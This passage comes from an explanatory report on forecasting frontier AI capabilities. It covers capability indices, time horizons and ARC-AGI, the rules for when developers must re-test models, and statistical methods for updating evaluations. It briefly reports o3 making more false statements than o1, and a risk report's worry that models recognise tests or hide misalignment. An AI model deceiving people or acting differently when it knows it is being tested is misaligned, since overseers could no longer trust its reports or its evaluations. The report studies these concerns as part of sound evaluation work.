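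Scores appear to rise more suddenly on steeper benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

A single scale can't describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in vision. Suppose such a model has an ability of 4 in mathematics and 0 in vision, and the index gives it the average, 2. If a mathematics test and a vision test both have D = 3 and a = 1, the index predicts a score of 27% on both, but the model scores 73% in mathematics and 5% in vision. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

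The index also contains no dates, so forecasting with it requires drawing a line through the scores of successive models and assuming that the line continues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes this use, as well as watching for sudden accelerations.

### Faster progress since 2024

The earlier trend did not continue. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

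Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each one predicted the following months. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

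WeirdML showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of older data to compare with. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training for. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest, so they are a poor basis for predicting how fast models will improve at medical advice or legal judgement.

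The cause of the acceleration is also less certain than the acceleration itself, because larger thinking budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and trained chains of thought all arrived within a few months of one another. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released.

A forecaster watching the index would have been slow to notice the change. Epoch AI's trend for the older kind of model gives a 90% range of about 127 to 138 for the next record as of mid-September 2024. o1-preview scored 136 and o1-mini 137, both high but within the range. Only the full o1, in December, fell clearly outside it, scoring 143 when the upper limit was about 139. Epoch AI drew this range later, using models up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview their planning puzzles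 and saw the change within about a week of its release.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability in units that are easier to picture. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

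METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
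| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Since 2019, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days. If GPT-4o's five-minute horizon had grown at that rate, o3, released eleven months later, would have had a horizon of about 15 minutes. Its actual horizon was eight times as long, a difference too large to be explained by the margins of error. For models released since 2024, METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days. That period begins some months before o1's release, so the estimate doesn't neatly separate reasoning models from earlier ones.

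Part of the faster rate came from the new tasks. Although the models were unchanged, the new tasks lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The growth rate is nevertheless more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong, however, if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which the public data can't rule out.

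The measurements became less certain as fewer tasks remained that models couldn't do. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. From May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

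In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

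### Two jumps and a new test: the ARC-AGI puzzles

Earlier models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 gave no indication of how well o3 would do. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

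The curve behind the ECI helps explain the jump. With ARC-AGI's steepness and difficulty, the formula gives a score of about 3% for GPT-4o, which has an ECI of 129, and 59% for the released o3, which has an ECI of 147. On such a steep test, an 18-point gain in ECI should raise the score sharply. But 18 points is about three years of progress at the older rate, so o3 was still a surprise. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

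ARC Prize immediately forecast that o3 might score below 30% on its next test, ARC-AGI-2, and it did. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as having the same format as the earlier test but more complex puzzles. When ARC-AGI-2 launched in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5 scored 0%, according to Data Phoenix, and the released o3 scored 3% that May.

The low scores later rose sharply. By November 2026, ARC Prize had recorded a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models.

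A score near zero is very weak evidence of how soon models will do well on a test. In the example with D = 3, a model with an ability of −2 should score 0.7% and one with −6 should score 0.01%. Both would probably solve none or one of a hundred puzzles, although the first is much closer to succeeding. ARC Prize noted in 2025 that the older, easier ARC-AGI-1 was still the more sensitive test for models at the time.

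### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking

A model can also exceed the trend in one field. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index like the ECI. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

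The sceptics had partly been comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Many of the first tests were also close to saturation, so the gap became visible only when researchers published harder ones.

Epoch AI could not say whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend at finding software flaws, because all the benchmarks were saturated. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also received a lot of money and computing credit for the search. In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A trend in exploiting flaws did not show how much the model had improved at finding them, even though both count as hacking.

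### Forecasts that missed, in both directions

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours. As Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best model at the time of the forecast had a time horizon of about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Within about a month, the forecast looked much too low. It also exceeded the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

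Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. That August, a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the best score was 75%.

METR's investigation of Anthropic surprised people again in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own version of the ECI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. The evidence included models that Anthropic hasn't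 released, so forecasters outside the company were fitting trends to incomplete data. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged.

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score may not predict performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of at least five hours in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolated time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

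Naam is right about that use of the chart, though METR never offered it as a measure of ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares models with people who are new to the project. The success rate in OpenAI's figures doubled in seven months, so progress on messier work was also fast, though from a lower starting point.

### Deciding when to test, and what

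Forecasts are accurate enough to plan with. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 135 and scores 10% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's steepness and difficulty. If the best ECI rises by 14 points a year, models will reach 50% in about nine months. At the older rate of 6 points a year, they will take about 21 months. An evaluator who needs a year to build a harder test should start now, because waiting for the score to rise would leave too little time.

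When the main risk is testing too late, the upper edge of the forecast is a better guide than the middle. For early December 2026, Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 169 for a new record-setting model, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. At the current rate, the upper edge is about five months ahead of the central line. A safety test scheduled for when the central line reaches a worrying level could therefore come about five months late, and Mythos Preview shows that capability in a single field can be even further ahead of the trend.

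Evaluators can use the same reasoning to choose what to test. Abilities that developers are training with automatic checks, such as programming and exploiting software flaws, are likely to change soonest. It also makes sense to run a benchmark more often if scores have just started to rise from a low level than if they have been at 95% for a year.

A forecast can't replace testing the new model, because it describes a typical next model rather than the particular one a developer releases. It is also of little use for predicting behaviour. More capable models score higher on nearly every benchmark in the ECI, which is why one number can summarise their results. But o3 made more false statements than o1 and was less willing than GPT-4o to help with harmful projects, and no single measure of ability would have predicted both.

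## When developers must test again

A developer can use forecasts to plan its tests, but it still has to decide which releases need a fresh safety evaluation and which can rely on an earlier model's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework for this. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but following it is one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

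### The first triggers: computation and the calendar

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so three times the computation, used three times as efficiently, counts as a ninefold increase. OpenAI (2023) called for new tests in its first framework after a doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, archived by AGORA) used a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

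DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows what a threshold based on training computation can miss. A common estimate of that computation multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For R1's base model, this gives:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as R1's. The reinforcement learning that made R1 so much better at mathematics took about 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the 2.8 million used to train the base model. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but R1's training compute alone would not have triggered the presumption.

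Effective compute should in principle count such a gain as an improvement in method. But a developer can't know how large the gain is until it tests the model, and the trigger was meant to determine when to test. A larger thinking budget is even harder to catch because it uses no training computation. The calendar rules suited reasoning models better because they counted three months of reinforcement learning regardless of how much computation it used.

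The Indian Express reports that METR, in its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the recent acceleration. If Anthropic still tested at fixed multiples of training computation, its models would now improve almost twice as much between tests as they did before October 2025.

### What replaced them

None of the three companies has kept its original numbers. OpenAI linked the change to reasoning models most directly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI therefore releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

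Anthropic's first revision, in October 2024, had a more practical reason. Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The previous round had finished three days late, and some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company dropped the fixed triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

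The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and the EU chapter.

| | What triggers a new assessment | What the developer must do | What it may inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | Report evaluations and overall risk, or analyse the new model separately | A joint analysis of similar models, if it justifies the grouping |
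| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a change that could reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | Run automated tests, then slower studies if its safety group asks for them | Existing safeguards, and often the verdict on a parent model |
| EU code | A new model, a material change, or six months for the most capable models | Assess the risks in full, or update the report to the EU's AI Office | Relief from some duties if the model is "similarly safe or safer" |

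Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not tie Risk Reports to model releases. Each report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. A model released publicly between reports needs its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already publicly analysed. If Anthropic judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

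OpenAI's rule covers new tools as well as new models. Adding a major feature or letting customers fine-tune an old model can require a new assessment if the earlier report no longer applies. The company tests with the highest capability settings and the best available scaffold, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

When OpenAI fine-tunes a model below its "High" threshold, or distils it by training another model on its output, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This exemption is sensible for a compressed copy of an old model. But R1 was also made by further training an existing model, so the exemption is safe only if someone runs at least a quick test.

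OpenAI's tests of Astra show how a quick evaluation can lead to a thorough one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after a few days of evaluations it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, its highest level. After further tests, it confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also applying tougher safeguards when it scaled up post-training, the stage that the old compute triggers handled worst.

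Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version of the model needed another assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, restructured the section on managing risk. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

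### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with reasoning models more explicitly. It lists further post-training, new tools and more computation when the model is used as changes that can outdate an earlier risk report. Providers must also run lighter tests during development, at points they can define by measures such as time, training computation or thinking budget.

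A provider may compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.

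The provider also has to know the reference model well. In practice, this usually limits the choice to the provider's own models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider doesn't have to publish a summary of the safety report either.

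The second condition requires the provider to test the new model before any earlier evaluation results carry over to it. This condition is weak when an old benchmark is saturated, because two models that both score 97% satisfy it even if one is far more dangerous.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer fully evaluates model A and releases it in January. In July, the developer releases model B, built on the same base model with six more months of reinforcement learning and a thinking budget ten times as large. B's total training computation is 5% higher than A's. On a quick virology test, A scores 40%, while B scores 41% with A's thinking budget and 58% with its own.

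Under Anthropic's rule from October 2024 to February 2026, B would have needed a comprehensive assessment because of its six months of post-training, regardless of the 5% or its scores.

Under its current rule, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases B if it considers B "significantly more capable". The policy sets no numerical threshold, but a rise from 40% to 58% would be hard to dismiss. If Anthropic decides that B isn't significantly more capable, the analysis can wait for the next Risk Report. Since the previous report was published in June, the next could come as late as December, five months after B's release. Anthropic would still publish a system card for B in July, but it doesn't hold system cards to the same standard of thoroughness.

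The EU code is clearer. B scores well above A, so it isn't similarly safe for biological risk, and the provider has to assess that risk in full. A careless provider might run the benchmark only with A's thinking budget, get 41% and call the difference negligible. Even then, B should fail the third condition, because its thinking budget is ten times A's, a known difference that could increase the risk.

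For this model, Anthropic's current policy is less strict than the old one because it replaced an automatic trigger with a judgement. The old trigger had a drawback, since it would also have required a comprehensive assessment after six months of trivial updates.

### What a developer can safely inherit

Developers can't feasibly repeat every evaluation for every release. The laboratory trial of novices and language models took eight weeks, and a company that releases a model every month or two can't run one each time. A minor change, such as a correction to a model's French grammar, doesn't need one. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests. Reusing earlier results for minor updates may even improve safety if it frees staff to test major ones properly.

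Whether the earlier model was found dangerous or harmless matters more than these savings. If it was dangerous, a developer can assume that its more capable successor is too and keep the safeguards, as companies now do for biological risks. If that assumption is wrong, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards and blocks some legitimate requests. If the earlier model was harmless, a developer who assumes the same of its successor could release a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned and distilled models assumes that an earlier reassuring result still holds, so it needs stronger evidence than an assumption of danger would.

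A forecast can justify caution in the same way. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI as a plausible main cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Anthropic could reasonably prepare based on its forecast.

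Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer skips the full evaluation whenever a model scores no more than 2 points above its predecessor. After ten such updates, the newest model could be 20 points ahead of the last fully tested one. Anthropic's comparison is open to this problem because an analysis in a system card is enough to make a model part of the baseline for the next one, though Anthropic's six-month limit on Risk Reports restricts how far the changes can add up. The EU code handles the problem better by comparing a new model with one that has itself met the code's requirements, not simply with its predecessor.

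Evidence about behaviour is the riskiest to carry over from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, in part, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that behaviour might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A good record in one model is weak evidence about the next. For example, o3 made more false statements than o1. The evidence is stronger if the training methods are similar.

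Developers have to test refusals again for a new model, because refusal behavior comes from the model's own training. Safeguard classifiers run separately from the model, so some of their test results should carry over.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company regards perplexity as the closest thing to a model's "IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so by itself it would miss much the same things as training computation does. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests, and evaluations of reasoning models would have to rely mostly on those.

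### Tests by governments and outside reviewers

Government testers can use tasks the developer has never seen, and sometimes knowledge the developer isn't allowed to have. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

The American and British AI safety institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of o1 in December 2024. o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the British team's apprentice-level challenges, it solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. An official who saw only one of these results could have concluded either that o1 was a clear advance or that the older evaluations still covered it, depending on which result it was.

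Less is public about government tests of the newest models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that AI companies have been the main source of information about AI's risks and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

Private reviewers fill part of the gap, but they depend on the developer for access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves because, according to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the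 evidence that METR had found most informative.

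## How to update an evaluation for a new model

Once somebody has decided to test a new model, they still have to make sure that the result shows what changed. A higher score can come from the model, the scaffold, a lucky run or a leaked question. This procedure helps to tell them apart:

1. Write down the old claim with its snapshot, test date, prompts, scaffold, thinking budget, number of attempts and scoring rule.
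2. Run the old model again in the old set-up, if the model still exists.
3. Run the new model in the old set-up, then run both models in a set-up tuned to the new one.
4. Add harder tasks before scores on the old ones approach the maximum.
5. Check for contamination and faulty questions.
6. Report the thinking budget, the number of attempts and the uncertainty with every score.
7. Set a date or an event after which somebody must retest the claim.

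The oldest evaluations are often the hardest to reconstruct because fewer papers recorded the details of the model they tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, among medical papers that named a model, 38.4% of those from 2023 gave a version, access date or similar detail, compared with 73.5% of those from 2026. If rerunning the old model gives a different score from the published one, the evaluator should find out why before testing anything else.

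The tuned set-up is meant to avoid the problem METR had with o1-preview, which looked weak in a scaffold built for earlier models. Evaluators should tune on tasks that aren't in the test, or the score will partly reflect tuning to those tasks.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and gets these invented results:

| | Old set-up | New set-up | Effect of the set-up |
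|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| New model | 45% | 62% | +17 points |
| Effect of the model | +5 points | +12 points | |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The standard error of the difference is about 5 points in both set-ups, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. In the old set-up, the difference is 5 points and the interval runs from 5 points worse to 15 points better, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported no clear progress. In the new set-up, the difference is 12 points and the interval runs from 2 to 22 points better.

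Comparing the old model's published score of 40% with the new model's 62% would exaggerate the progress. The difference is 22 points, but the old model would have gained 10 points from the new set-up alone, scoring 50%. If the old model is no longer available, nobody can run it with the new set-up, so the 22 points can't be divided between model and set-up.

The new set-up also seems to help the new model more than the old one, adding 17 points instead of 10. But that 7-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

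### Comparing the models task by task

The calculation above does not account for both models having attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and comparing results task by task removes much of that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors.

Suppose the results overlap like this:

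| Number of tasks | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 70 | 90 |
| Only the new model succeeds | 20 | 34 |
| Only the old model succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Both models fail | 100 | 66 |

Only the tasks on which the models differ provide evidence about which is better. If b is the number that only the new model solves, c the number that only the old one solves, and n the total, then:

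$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2 / n}}{n}$$

Pairing reduces the standard error to 2.7 points in the old set-up and 3.2 in the new one. The differences are still 5 and 12 points, but their intervals are now about −0.3 to 10.3 and 5.7 to 18.3. The first interval includes zero, so the result from the old set-up is some evidence of progress but not quite enough to establish it. Pairing doesn't correct for the points that the new model loses because the old set-up doesn't suit it. It also reduces the standard error only if the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, the standard error would return to about 5 points.

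Near-copies among the tasks increase the standard error. If the 200 tasks consisted of 50 groups of four that always pass or fail together, the unpaired standard error would double to about 10 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, says that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related answers.

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an old finding carries over. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a better method, setting in advance the largest difference that would count as no real change. If the evaluator sets it at 5 points, the 200 tasks would be too few. Even if both models scored exactly 40% on them, the unpaired interval would extend almost 10 points each way. Narrowing it to 5 points each way would take about 740 tasks.

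### The same model can score differently twice

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run can give a different score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. One was the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

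Reported standard deviations between runs are 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the range of scores, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. Even at 5 points, the difference between two single runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a developer could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

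This seems to have happened with Open-RS, three models trained further from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Their makers reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the 2024 AIME, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as 30 problems. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from that variation to 1.6 points. Extra runs don't make the 30 problems a better sample of mathematics, so the evaluator still needs more problems to draw conclusions about the subject as a whole.

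Fewer runs may be enough for larger tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging repeated runs reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

Hardware and software also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and that another model scored 22.2% with one testing package and 17.7% with another. They mostly tested small models, so the scores of leading models may vary less. It is still safest to rerun the old model at the same time and on the same system as the new one.

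A simple check is to run the whole comparison on two sets of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends. If the method finds a difference between the two sets, it isn't ready to compare different models.

### Consistency as well as best performance

An average score doesn't show how dependable a model is. The new model's 62% could mean that it always solves 62% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has a 62% chance of solving any task on each attempt. In the second case, the model would solve 98% of tasks at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.38⁴) but only 15% of them every time (0.62⁴). The 98% matters if a program can check the attempts and keep a correct one, and the 15% matters if the model has to work unattended.

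*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures both best performance and consistency on easy questions. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeated run. Across all 18 models, the gap between best performance and consistency ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

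These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. This selection may also make those five models look worse relative to newer ones, because some of the mistakes that got questions included were due to chance.

Evaluators can reword an old test's questions to check whether a model answers them consistently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) did this with 21 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It also solved at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had originally missed. A retest that uses only the published wording can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability.

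### Harder tasks, bad questions and leaked answers

Saturated tests can hide large differences between models. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test in the same field but were 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat.

The evaluator should add harder tasks while the old ones still distinguish between models, and run both sets for a while. Otherwise nobody can tell how the new scores relate to the old ones. The evaluator can also use tasks without a maximum score. *The Endless Exam* (2026) has 69 mathematical construction problems whose best possible answers appear to be unknown, so a model can score above the best reference answer. Such tasks work only where a computer can measure how good an answer is, which rules out most medical advice.

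Some of the questions that a new model still gets wrong on an old test may be faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. One depended on a picture that the data set didn't include. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No doctor has reviewed the 107 questions, so some may be hard rather than faulty, but questions that every model misses are a good place to start looking for errors.

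An evaluator can check for contamination by comparing a model's gain over its starting model on old public questions with its gain on new ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. LIMR scored 10 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 AIME but about 1 point lower on the 2025 contest. They call this overfitting, meaning that the training improved performance on the familiar test more than the underlying skill. Comparing gains is safer than comparing raw scores because the 2025 contest may have been harder, and the starting model also did worse on it.

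Test makers can also keep some questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a separate private set for checking whether models do better on the public questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* reports that the test makers also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers people could easily find online.

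### A reporting checklist: VERSIO-AI

Updating an evaluation is much easier if the original study describes its set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test a named model. It includes the model's exact version, the test date, the reasoning settings, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs.

They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three core items:

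- the exact model version;
- whether the conclusions concern the best models available, the models people commonly use or one particular class of model;
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that setting.

They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper. A study of a small, cheap model could pass if it presented its results as evidence about commonly used models, but not if it presented them as evidence about frontier models.

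The core items leave out the test date, the thinking budget and the number of attempts, all of which a later evaluator needs. The separate specification for journals requires the version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled it with the core items. The final version should include the date, since reporting it takes only a few words and they had to guess it for most papers in their own audit.

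A checklist also can't show whether researchers chose good prompts, only whether they described them. And journals may not enforce it. Under CONSORT-AI, a guideline for medical trials, researchers should already report the version of the AI system, but they often leave it out. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think enforcing the existing rules when papers are submitted would be enough. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but acknowledge that only a separate study could show whether the checklist caused any improvement.

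### Trials in which the model can be replaced

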